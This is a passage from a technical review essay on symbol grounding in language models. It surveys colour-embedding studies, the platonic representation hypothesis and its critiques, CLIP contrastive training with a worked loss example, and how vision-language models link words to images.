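A second measure gave a much more impressive result. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from embeddings to CIELAB positions on five-sixths of the chips and tested it on the rest. For BERT, the share of variation the map explained was up to 0.76 higher than in a control with shuffled colours. However, part of this result probably comes from the study's design. They represented each chip by averaging the embeddings of the names people had given it, weighted by how many people chose each name. Those weights come from people who were looking at the chip, and they contain a lot of information about its colour. With only 18 words and embeddings of about a thousand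 numbers, a linear map can in principle recover the weights almost whatever the embeddings are. Simple counts of which words occur beside each colour word scored 0.72, which fits this explanation, so the looser correlation is safer to rely on.

Larger versions of BERT matched the colours better than smaller ones. Words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched worse, presumably because people who use these phrases aren't describing a colour. Appearing often in statements like "the banana is yellow" made no measurable difference, although Merrill and colleagues thought this kind of assertion might let a learner infer meaning indirectly.

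### Teaching a few and testing the rest

Michael's octopus learned "lavender" from a handful of demonstrations of other colours. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, ran a similar test on four sizes of GPT-2 and on the much larger GPT-3. Each prompt listed 63 colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers from 0 to 255 that set how much red, green and blue light a screen emits. Six were the primary and secondary colours, and the other 57 all came from one region of colour space, such as the reds. The model then had to name a colour outside that region, such as navy blue, from its code.

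The web is full of tables of RGB codes, so a model might have memorised them. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space, so that every name had the wrong code but kept its distances from the other names. They compare this to being lost in the woods, where someone who is told that east is north can validly infer that south is to the west. In a third version, they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the structure.

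They ran similar tests with compass directions and with words such as "left" and "top", showing each direction by the position of a single 1 in a small grid of zeros. The table gives the share of untaught words for which GPT-3's first answer was right.

| | True world | Rotated world | Random world | Guessing among the relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | Under 1% |
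| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| "Left", "top" and similar | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |

Rotation barely lowered GPT-3's score, so it was using the relations between the words and not just repeating codes. The GPT-2 models got no more than 14% on any of the three in the true world. But 23% is a low score, particularly as the marking was lenient and accepted "red" when the answer was "deep tuscan red". GPT-3's mistakes were at least sensible, such as "wine" for dark red. On average its answers were 96 units from the right colour, compared with 175 for a colour name picked at random.

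An RGB code is also text, so GPT-3 connected words with numbers and never processed an image. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that few concepts can be put into a prompt this way without losing something, and that colours and directions are favourable cases.

### Smells, tastes and movements

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) covers far more of the vocabulary. Four models rated about 4,442 words on 18 scales, with the same instructions as human raters. Seven of the scales concern no particular sense and include how pleasant a word is and how easy it is to picture. Six measure how strongly people experience what the word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. The last five measure how strongly they experience it by moving the foot,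 hand, mouth, torso or head.

People's ratings differ, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between pairs of people as the standard. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, had trained only on text. GPT-3.5 was not detectably further from people than people were from each other on four of the seven non-sensory scales, and the same was true of PaLM on two. Both models were detectably further on all 11 scales for the senses and movement. Movement may be hardest partly because people seldom write about details such as which muscles they use to pick up a cup.

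The other two models, GPT-4 and Gemini, were also trained on images, and they improved most on the scales that go with vision in human ratings. How closely a scale was tied to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. This suggests that images helped, but the pairs are not well matched, since GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much besides images. Images also seem unlikely to explain GPT-4's improvement on taste, which has almost nothing to do with vision in human ratings. On that scale, the gap between a model's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other shrank from 2.79 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 to 0.05 for GPT-4.

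The scales also measure something easier than perception. To rate "flower" high for smell, a model needs only the fact that flowers have a smell, which is common in text. It could rate every word correctly without having learned what a rose smells like.

### Matching a language model to a vision model

Researchers can also compare a language model with a vision model, a network trained on images. If the two models represent the world with the same structure, Bender and Koller's system, which has unpaired text and photographs, might be able to match them by itself.

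Søgaard's argument that reference is learnable from raw text depends on this possibility. The argument uses a radio tuned to a talk station, with a language model and a one-pixel camera built in. From the talk, the radio learns that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts and "yellow" and "turquoise" in slightly different ones. If its colour words end up in the same shape as its camera's colours, it can match the two with no help, unless the colours happen to lie at equal distances on a sphere. (The exception should be wider, because any symmetry is enough to spoil the match. The corners of a rectangle aren't all equally far apart, but a rectangle still fits onto itself in four ways.)

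Søgaard also tested this on real models, BERT and the vision model ResNet152. A linear map, fitted on a sample of images paired with their words, projected new images into BERT's space. In 68% of cases, the right word was among the 100 nearest out of 79,059 candidates, whereas random guessing would succeed about once in 800 tries. This is good evidence that the two spaces have similar shapes, but weaker evidence that a learner could do without anchors, since the map was fitted on known pairs.

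Other studies have used fewer known word-picture pairs, or none. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a simulated learner, built by Aho and colleagues, that had to match two new words with two new pictures. It chose correctly about 80% of the time when it knew 21 other words and about 90% when it knew 83, while guessing would give 50%. Schnaus and colleagues used no known pairs. With ten categories, a computer can check all 3.6 million possible matchings, and in the best case they got every category right. A method that could handle larger problems correctly classified 51.1% of the pictures in a standard ten-category collection, against 10% for guessing. Both results involve only ten clearly distinct categories, far fewer than the vocabulary of English covers.

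### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known general claim of this kind in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They think neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of things on a wall. Huh and colleagues treat images and text as two sets of shadows of the same reality, which larger models with more data represent more accurately. They infer that a language model would have some visual grounding even if it had never been trained on images, and that paired images and text might mainly make learning faster.

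They support this with a derivation for an idealised world. The world is a sequence of events, and each event produces exactly one image and exactly one description. A model learns embeddings $f$ by telling observations that occur close together in time from observations drawn at random. If it learns perfectly, then up to a constant

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

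The left side is the similarity of two embeddings, and the right side measures how much more often $a$ and $b$ occur together than they would by chance. Because images and descriptions both correspond one to one with events, the right side is the same for two images as for their two descriptions. A vision model and a language model would therefore learn the same similarities.

The argument depends mostly on the one-to-one condition, which real images and sentences don't satisfy. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Colour may come closer to meeting the condition. They estimated similarities between colours from which colours occur together in photographs, and separately from language models, and both methods produced roughly the same layout.

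To measure agreement between real models, they used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures whose embeddings were closest to it in the vision model. For its caption, they found the ten closest captions in the language model. The score is the average overlap between the two sets of neighbours,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}, \qquad k = 10,$$

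where $n$ is the number of captioned pictures. For a picture of a coconut palm, the vision model might find trees and beaches, while the language model finds captions about fruit and islands. If two of the ten are the same items, the palm scores 0.2.

Better language models scored higher, which is the main evidence for convergence, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

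### How much of the agreement is real?

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how it is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways larger models can get higher scores without having more in common. On many measures, unrelated sets of embeddings score as more similar when the embeddings have more dimensions but the number of samples stays the same. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to get a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times to find the scores that chance alone would produce, and counted only similarity above that level. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of the embeddings then disappeared. The overlap in which items were neighbours remained, but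 the similarity in the distances to those neighbours did not.

A learner trying to match words with perceptions may gain as much from knowing which items are neighbours as from knowing every distance between them. On the hue circle, both leave the same 12 possible pairings of words with hues.

The neighbours are also only roughly right. The original test used 1,024 captioned pictures, and Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that two models can agree in so small a collection because there are few better matches available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of between 0.35 and 0.62. In the larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a picture of a car may be a car in the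 same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same model of car, and both are reasonable matches. When the researchers set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, agreement held steady as the collection grew. Newer language models also failed to continue the upward trend when the researchers ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

Short captions can leave out the pose, so Koepke and colleagues tried generated captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions helped, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. With the longer captions, vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models on a measure dominated by the broadest differences between pictures. They reached only 51–58% on a measure that takes account of the whole ordering of similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*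 (2026) similarly reports that agreement weakens as the standard for counting two similarities as equal gets stricter. Much of the dispute is over which standard to use, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that studies with different criteria have reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

How much a learner needs to recover from text depends on its goal. The word "car" covers cars in every pose, so coarse structure could be enough to match words with kinds of thing, but not to work out how a particular car looks from behind.

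To calculate the score, the researcher has to know which caption goes with which picture, information the models don't have. Even a perfect score would not supply it. On the hue circle, the distances agree perfectly under all 12 pairings, so they can't be used to tell which pairing is right.

The newest test supporting convergence goes beyond comparing embeddings. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated the direction in a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce each word, then looked for a single rotation that turns one model's directions into another's. After fitting the rotation on 1,446 words, they took the vector from the "dog" direction to the "elephant" direction in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's internal representation of a photograph of a dog.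 The vision-language model then answered that the picture showed an elephant.

That model had trained on images with text, so the link might have come from that training. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test on image classifiers that had never trained on text. With a rotation fitted on just under 600 category names, the language model's direction for a new category raised that category's score above almost all the others. This is hard to explain if the two kinds of model share only a few broad groupings. But people had sorted the classifiers' training pictures into categories that English has nouns for, so some of the shared shape may have come from the labels. The fit also used a fair number of anchors. Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the $d + 1$ rule requires far more anchors than it does for colour.

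Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is a shared structure, and their representational alignment hypothesis extends the claim to sound and recordings of brain activity. They reject the Platonic view that models are discovering reality as it is in itself. The structure might instead come from the methods that produce embeddings, from the way human brains process information, or from the surroundings people happen to have on Earth, since people supplied all the data. This is a serious objection to the Platonic view, but a much weaker one to the idea that text preserves the structure of human perception, which requires only that human descriptions and human photographs share a structure.

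### An index without its contents

Xie and Alanwar would say that even if text preserved the shape of things in every detail, it would still lack what they look like. On their account, a word is an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share, and people hold the contents in their minds. Text contains the indices and the relations between them. A model can learn from text which entries are similar and how they combine, but the contents come from the senses, so a model without senses has to guess what is in an entry from its neighbours.

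In one parlour game, a player describes a picture and another, who can't see it, tries to draw it. The drawing differs from the original but is close enough for a third person to guess what the picture shows. The game works because the person drawing has seen trees and houses before. Someone who had never seen anything could recover much less of the picture from the same description.

The line between index and content is not perfectly sharp, because text also contains measurements. A model that has read that violet has the RGB code (143, 0, 255) knows more than where "violet" sits among the other colour words. A digital camera produces the same kind of code for each pixel, so such a model could find violet things as soon as somebody connected one, with no demonstrations. But it would need the camera, and few words have a code that anyone has written down. (Whether a matching shape would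 amount to reference is a further dispute.)

People blind from birth are the nearest human comparison, and philosophers since John Locke have doubted that they can have coherent knowledge of colour. Abdou and colleagues cite two studies that suggest otherwise. Saysani and colleagues (2018) found that people born blind have a striking grasp of which colours are similar, and Kim and colleagues (2020) found the same for the colours of objects. But Xie and Alanwar report that blind and sighted people's knowledge of how animals look agrees on most points and diverges on colour.

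Touch may explain some of this. A blind person can feel the shape of a cat or a toy elephant, and Xu and colleagues caution that people without sight can draw on touch and other senses, which a text-only model cannot. Only sight detects colour, so colour is the fairest comparison with a model. Blind people's impressive knowledge of how colours are related must come largely from language, but it doesn't enable them to pick out a red cup.

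In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind, who knew shapes by touch, could tell them apart by sight when first able to see. Huh and colleagues expect that such a person could not at first but would learn to after a little visual experience. They cite a 2011 study by Held and colleagues, in which children born blind gained their sight and quickly learned to match what they saw with what they had felt.

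## How does training on paired images and text link words to what they name?

A caption links words only loosely to what they name. On the hue circle, somebody pointed to the red hue and said "red", whereas a holiday photograph captioned "Max and his new ball, Brighton" connects a whole caption with a whole scene. Nothing shows which word goes with which part of the picture, or that "new" and "Brighton" may not go with any part of it. A learner has to work that out by comparing many pairs.

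### Word vectors and word classifiers

Early attempts began with word vectors, which are embeddings computed from the words that occur near each word in text, and added numbers computed from pictures. Beinborn, Botschen and Gurevych (2018), in *Multimodal Grounding for Language Processing*, survey these methods. The most direct one, fusion, puts the two lists of numbers end to end:

$$v(c) = \alpha\, v_{\text{text}}(c) \frown (1-\alpha)\, v_{\text{image}}(c).$$

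Here $c$ is a concept such as "cat", the image vector is an average over many pictures of cats, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the text gets. The combined vector can capture that cats look like panthers and that people write about cats much as they write about dogs. But it can't be used to name what a picture shows, because the image and text halves have separate coordinates, so we can't measure how close a picture is to a word.

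Other researchers named objects by mapping pictures into the space of word vectors, as Søgaard did with ResNet152 and BERT. Zarrieß and Schlangen (2017), in *Obtaining referential word meanings from visual and distributional information*, point out that word vectors place "car" near "van" but also near "street", so the map has to place pictures of cars and streets close together, although they look nothing alike.

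Zarrieß and Schlangen wanted to model what they called "referential word meaning", and compared the map with a design that gives every word its own classifier. The classifier for "house" takes the visual features of an image region and returns a probability that "house" is a suitable name for it. It is trained with every region that somebody called a house as a positive example and all other regions as negative examples. To name a new region, the program runs every classifier and picks the word with the highest probability. This design comes close to Harnad's proposal of names attached to detectors.

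The training set had about 73,000 image regions and the test set had 6,208, covering 159 object names. In 49.3% of tests, the classifiers' first choice was a noun that a person had used for the object, compared with 48.3% for the map. Combining the scores of both models with those of a third, whose classifiers were trained partly on text similarity, gave 52.2%. Text therefore helped a little, but most of the classifiers' accuracy came from the pictures. The scores look low partly because people name similar objects in such different ways. For buildings in this collection, they wrote "house", "buildings", "large structure" and "roof thingy".

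If every word has a separate classifier, each new word needs its own examples, and nobody is going to collect several hundred for an obscure expression like "roof thingy."

### Choosing the right caption

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, gets round this with a network that produces a classifier for any phrase. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They first trained a network to write each image's caption, but it learned slowly because people write all sorts of things next to a picture. A simpler network, which predicted the words in the caption but not their order, learned to recognise object categories three times as fast. Training the network only to match captions to images made learning another four times as efficient.

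This is contrastive training, and one step of it goes as follows.

1. The training procedure takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions. For CLIP, $N$ was 32,768.
2. An image encoder turns each image into an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. The procedure scales every embedding to length 1.
3. It computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and caption $j$ for every combination. This fills a table with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, with the true pairs on the diagonal.
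4. It divides the similarities by a number $\tau$, called the temperature, and converts each row into probabilities that add up to 1. It then does the same for each column.
5. It adjusts both encoders slightly to raise the probabilities on the diagonal.

The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} - \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

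The first term measures how well the model matches image $i$ to its caption, and the second measures how well it matches caption $i$ to its image. A model that guessed at random among 32,768 captions would have a loss of about 10.4.

In this example, a single row has only three captions. The image is a photograph of a dog running after a ball, and the temperature is 0.07, CLIP's initial value in training.

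| Caption | Similarity | Divided by 0.07 | Exponential | Probability | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog chasing a ball" | 0.30 | 4.29 | 72.7 | 0.771 | −3.27 |
| "a cat asleep on a sofa" | 0.20 | 2.86 | 17.4 | 0.185 | +2.64 |
| "a red bus" | 0.10 | 1.43 | 4.2 | 0.044 | +0.63 |

The loss for this row is $-\log 0.771 \approx 0.26$. The temperature matters a good deal, because at a temperature of 1 the same similarities would give probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, hardly better than guessing.

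The last column shows how fast the loss would rise if one similarity rose and the others stayed the same. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derive these slopes. With $P_{ij}$ for the probability of caption $j$ given image $i$, and $L_i$ for the loss of the row,

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ii}} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j\neq i} P_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{1}{\tau}P_{ij} \quad (j \neq i).$$

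Training pulls the matching caption toward the image exactly as strongly as it pushes all the wrong captions away combined. It pushes the cat caption about four times as strongly as the bus caption because the encoders gave the cat caption a higher similarity to the image. If training raised the dog caption's similarity to 0.35 and lowered the cat caption's to 0.15, the loss would fall to 0.08.

*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives the corresponding result for the image's embedding. The step that lowers the loss fastest moves it towards the right caption's embedding and away from a weighted average of the wrong captions' embeddings, which in this row is 81% cat and 19% bus. The encoder computes the image's embedding from the pixels, so training produces roughly that movement by changing the encoder's connections.

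Training only compares whole captions with whole images, so none of this singles out the word "dog". But other batches contain "our dog at the beach" and "dog asleep in a basket", and the main thing their pictures share is a dog. A change to the model that brings captions containing "dog" closer to pictures containing dogs lowers the loss for all these pairs, while a change that connects "dog" with sand helps with only the beach pair. Over enough pairs, the accidental connections tend to cancel out. Connections that nearly always hold in photographs don't cancel, so "dog" may end up partly connected with grass and leads.

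The loss also doesn't allow for captions that fit more than one picture. A batch of 32,768 pairs probably includes several photographs of dogs with balls, and training pushes each one away from the others' captions. Wang and Liu studied a similar problem in models trained on images alone. At a temperature of 0.07, the embeddings spread out evenly, while at 0.2 they formed more sensible clusters of similar images. CLIP adjusts its temperature during training.

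To classify an image with the trained model, you embed the candidate names with the text encoder and choose the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. A candidate can be any phrase, even an informal one like "roof thingy", although CLIP may not be good at recognizing what it describes.

### What the loss doesn't require

If we add a fourth caption, "a ball chasing a dog", to the row above, a model that ignores word order has to give it the same similarity as the right caption, 0.30. The right caption's probability then drops to 0.44 and the loss rises to 0.83. However good the model became at everything else, its loss on this row could not fall below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

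Captions from the internet rarely come with another caption that has the same words in a different order. The wrong captions in a batch nearly always contain different words, so a model can usually find the right one from its words alone, whatever their order. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, using two standard collections of captioned photographs. When they shuffled the words of every caption, most of the models matched captions with photographs only slightly less well than before. The same was true when they cut each photograph into pieces and rearranged them. As a remedy, they added reordered captions and very similar images to the batches.

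Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that CLIP's image and text embeddings each record which colour goes with which shape. They used computer-generated scenes of simple coloured shapes, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. CLIP picked the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. But simple linear classifiers, trained to read the colour of a particular shape from a single embedding, were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for captions, where guessing gives 12%.

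So each encoder records which colour belongs to which shape, but comparing the two embeddings loses that information. The researchers recovered much of it by applying a single linear map, trained with swapped captions, to the caption embeddings. The evidence that the encoders record these pairings is stronger for images than for captions. When the researchers trained control encoders to detect colours without connecting them to shapes, the linear classifiers still scored 85% on the captions, but only 66% on the images.

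This fits the account of the loss. Training links words to images to the extent that the link helps distinguish one pair from another. Other information stays unlinked, even when both encoders represent it.

### From matching captions to writing them

CLIP can score how well a caption matches an image, but it can't generate text. A chatbot that answers questions about a photograph needs a language model, so developers usually join an image encoder to a language model already trained on text.

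A typical encoder divides an image 224 pixels square into patches 14 pixels square, which makes 256 patches, and returns one vector for each. A learned mapping, often just a multiplication by a matrix, converts these into vectors of the same length as the language model's own token embeddings. The system puts them in front of the text, and the language model processes them as if they were 256 extra words. If $v_1,\dots,v_m$ are the image vectors and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ the tokens of the text, the loss is

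$$L = -\sum_t \log P(w_t \mid v_1,\dots,v_m,\, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

This training is ordinary next-token prediction with image vectors placed before the text. After "a photo of a", the words "dog", "cat" and "bus" are all quite likely based on the text alone, so the model can predict the next word better only by using the image vectors.

In LLaVA, a well-known model of this type, the mapping is what *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) calls a "thin projector" into a language model whose connections stay fixed while the mapping is trained. This takes little training because the mapping only has to send pictures of dogs somewhere that makes "dog" a likely next word, and the language model has already learned the rest from text. But the encoder can't adapt to the language model, so if it has discarded some detail of the image, no mapping can recover it.

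Many of these encoders descend from CLIP. One common choice is SigLIP 2, for which Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) added caption writing and image-only tasks to the original image-text training.

The alternative, which *More Than Seeing* (2026) calls native multimodal pre-training, is to train a single model from scratch on mixed sequences of image patches and text, again counting the loss only on the text. The connections that handle the word "dog" then develop together with those that handle pictures of dogs.

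### What current models use

Most vision-language models still join a pretrained language model to a separately pretrained encoder, according to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026). But *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards including images from the start, and gives Llama 4, Gemini and Kimi K2.5 as examples. The details come mainly from developers who publish their models' weights.

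A model described as "natively multimodal" may or may not have a separate vision encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) uses the phrase for all the Gemma 4 models, but most of them have a separate vision encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters (adjustable connections), which the developers left unchanged while they trained the language model. Only the 12-billion-parameter version has no vision encoder. It cuts the image into patches 48 pixels square and turns each one into a token-like vector with a single matrix multiplication. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) counts this model and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, as the first large open-weight models to handle text, sound and images without encoders. Moonshot AI gave Kimi K3 a vision encoder, but started it from random values and trained it alongside the language model.

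It's hard to tell which design works best by comparing finished products, because they also differ in size, data and cost. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) therefore built all the versions themselves, using the same data and the same total amount of computing for each, including any used on the encoder beforehand. They tested each version on 16 sets of questions about images.

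An image encoder trained from scratch with the language model did as well as encoders pretrained with contrastive or other methods. Extra pretraining of the encoder didn't help with the questions, even when the researchers didn't count the compute it used. Models without an encoder did worse, even when the language model had as many extra parameters as the encoder would have added. But parameters reserved for images worked about as well as a separate encoder when placed in the early layers of the language model.

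Contrastive training is therefore one way to link words with images, and predicting the next word after an image seems to work equally well. Although Brown and colleagues trained their models "from scratch", every version learned to make this link from captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an existing vision-language model that could already do it.

Studies disagree about when to introduce images during training. Brown and colleagues found that using text alone for at least the first quarter of training made answers about images worse, even when the total number of images was the same. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) reports that adding images late gives a lower loss on vision but a higher one on text. The models that received images late switched abruptly to image-rich data, which may explain some of the difference. The advantage for vision is also inversely proportional to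 the square root of the model's size, so quadrupling the size would halve the advantage.

### Where the link forms inside a network

A falling loss shows that a model has connected words with images, but not how. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated when the connection appears and which parts of the network carry it.

Wu and colleagues began with CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with small children that includes notes on what is going on, such as a child taking a book from its mother. They gave every word two unrelated code numbers, one for its use in the scene notes and another for its use in speech. Before training, the two codes for "book" were as different to the model as the codes for "book" and "giraffe", so any link between them had to come from training.

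The models started from random values and learned only to predict the next token. For the test, the researchers chose 100 common nouns and wrote ten short contexts for each that had not appeared in training. In one, the scene describes a child who asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The model should predict the spoken word "book" next. In the control, the scene contains a toy instead, and the researchers measured the probability the model still gave to "book".

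The measure uses surprisal, $s(w \mid c) = -\log P(w \mid c)$, which is high when the model gives word $w$ a low probability in context $c$. For a noun $v$, the grounding information gain is

$$G(v) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{n=1}^{10}\frac{1}{99}\sum_{u \neq v}\Big[s\big(v_{\text{speech}} \mid c_n(u_{\text{scene}})\big) - s\big(v_{\text{speech}} \mid c_n(v_{\text{scene}})\big)\Big],$$

where $c_n(u_{\text{scene}})$ is the $n$th context with noun $u$ in the scene. If a model gave "book" a probability of 2% after a scene with a book and 0.1% after a scene with a toy, that comparison would contribute $\log 20 \approx 3$.

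In transformers, the usual design for language models, surprisal after the matching scene fell steadily throughout training. After mismatched scenes it levelled off early, so the gain kept growing. The same happened in Mamba-2, a newer design called a state-space model, but not in LSTMs, an older design that processes a text one token at a time and compresses everything so far into a running summary. Wu and colleagues suggest that LSTMs fail because they compress the past and can't retrieve a particular item from it. However, Mamba-2 also keeps a running summary, so compression can't be the whole explanation.

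Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had merely memorised which scene words and spoken words occur together. Early in training, the words whose scene and spoken forms appeared together most often had the largest gains. Later this relationship weakened while the gains kept rising, so the researchers infer that the models had learned something more general. That's plausible, but the relationship would also weaken if the rarer words had caught up.

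They looked for the link in attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In a 12-layer transformer, the flow of information from the scene word to the point just before the spoken word was weak at first, rose sharply later, and was strongest in layers 7 to 9. Two kinds of head stood out: "gather" heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the scene word, and "aggregate" heads, which carry it from there to the point where the model is about to predict the spoken word. For an average test context, there were almost no aggregate heads after 500 training steps, about two by step 5,000, and nearly seven by step 20,000.

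The researchers then switched heads off by setting their outputs to zero. At step 20,000, the model's average surprisal at the right word was 4.77. Switching off the aggregate heads raised it to 5.62, which more than halves the word's typical probability. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76, and switching off the gather heads didn't raise it either. This is good causal evidence that the aggregate heads link words to what they name. But the link is modest, since even a surprisal of 4.77 corresponds to a probability below 1%, and these small models were far from reliably naming what was in the scene.

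The CHILDES experiment also uses no images. Its "scene" is a written description with its own code numbers, and Wu and colleagues accept that one can see the experiment as a study of how symbols connect with other symbols. By itself, the experiment would be evidence about relational meaning.

They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. The image encoder, DINOv2, had trained only on pictures, so it had not already learned to link them with words. For the mismatched condition, an image generator painted over only the object. This is a fairly strict control, because the rest of the scene can still suggest the object, as a kitchen suggests a refrigerator. The gain was smaller than in the text version but followed the same course. At the end of training, switching off heads that drew mainly on the object's part of the image raised surprisal from 7.69 to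 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. An earlier check, at step 20,000 of 300,000, had found no such difference, so the heads became important only later.

Wu and colleagues found many similar heads in LLaVA-1.5, a full-sized vision-language model, but didn't systematically test the effect of removing them. LLaVA is also harder to interpret. Its image encoder comes from CLIP, so the image vectors already contain some of the connection between words and pictures before the language model receives them.

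### What captions leave out

Captions, like most text, seldom mention obvious facts. Beinborn and colleagues give the examples that birds have wings and violins are brown. Photographs partly make up for this because they show the wings even when the caption doesn't mention them, so a model can learn to connect "bird" with a winged shape. But the word "wing" probably appears mostly in captions where something about the wing was worth remarking on, so the model gets little training in picking out ordinary wings. Koishigarina and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schrodi and colleagues, which found that this imbalance, with images containing far more information than their captions, limits how closely image and text embeddings can align.

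Some text that accompanies images hardly describes them. Radford and colleagues examined an existing collection of 100 million photographs, many of which had titles like "20160716_113957.JPG" or descriptions that gave the camera's exposure settings. When they kept only the photographs with titles or descriptions in ordinary English, about 15 million remained. Captions generated by another model are longer and tidier, but their content depends on what that model tends to include.

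Abstract words pose a different problem because their pictures have little in common. An image search for "happiness" might return a wedding, a beach and a dog, whereas a search for "ladder" returns ladders. In the studies that Beinborn and colleagues survey, adding pictures improved the vectors of concrete words but made little or no difference to those of abstract words. Pictures of a verb can vary nearly as much. An adult drinking beer looks very little like a zebra drinking water, and a still photograph may not show whether anyone is swallowing.

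The largest omission from paired images and text is the speaker's purpose. Even the choice of noun depends on it to some extent. Zarrieß and Schlangen note that people readily call a robin a "bird" but call a penguin a "penguin", since "bird" would do little to help somebody find one. Their phrases came from a game in which one player describes an object and another has to find it, so every phrase has a known purpose and either achieves it or doesn't. A caption copied from a web page has no record of whether its author wanted to sell the house or complain about the roof, or of whether the caption worked. But the purpose in the game is always to identify an object. A model could learn from it which window somebody means by "the window on the left" without seeing any examples of somebody wanting a window opened.

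## Do models that have seen images represent word meanings differently?

If training on captioned photographs teaches a model to connect "cucumber" with a long green shape, that connection might also help when the model is given only text. The model might be better at judging that a cucumber is greener than a dune, or that "cucumber" is a more concrete word than "justice". These questions don't require images, so researchers can also ask them of text-only models and compare the answers.

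Studies have found mostly small differences between models that have seen images and models that haven't. Images help with some kinds of word knowledge, mainly for words that name visible things and mainly when the model has had little text to learn from.

### What a fair comparison needs

If a vision-language model does better than a text-only model on questions about cucumbers, the reason may be that it is larger, newer or better trained. Its training text also includes many captions, and it could learn that cucumbers are green from "sliced green cucumber on a board" without any picture. A fair test would compare two models of the same size and design, trained in the same way on the same text, including the captions, with only one also given the pictures.

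Few studies use matched pairs of models. Xu and colleagues, for example, compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which are not a matched pair. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence from matched pairs as sparse and mixed. One vision-language model, FLAVA, scored about 8 points higher than its text-only counterpart on a set of language tests, while another, Molmo, did worse on text-only tests than the language model it was built on.

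Researchers can get matched models in two ways. They can train small models from scratch and control everything, though the results may not carry over to large models. Or they can compare a full-sized language model with a vision-language model later built from it, but the later model has usually had extra training on text as well as on images.

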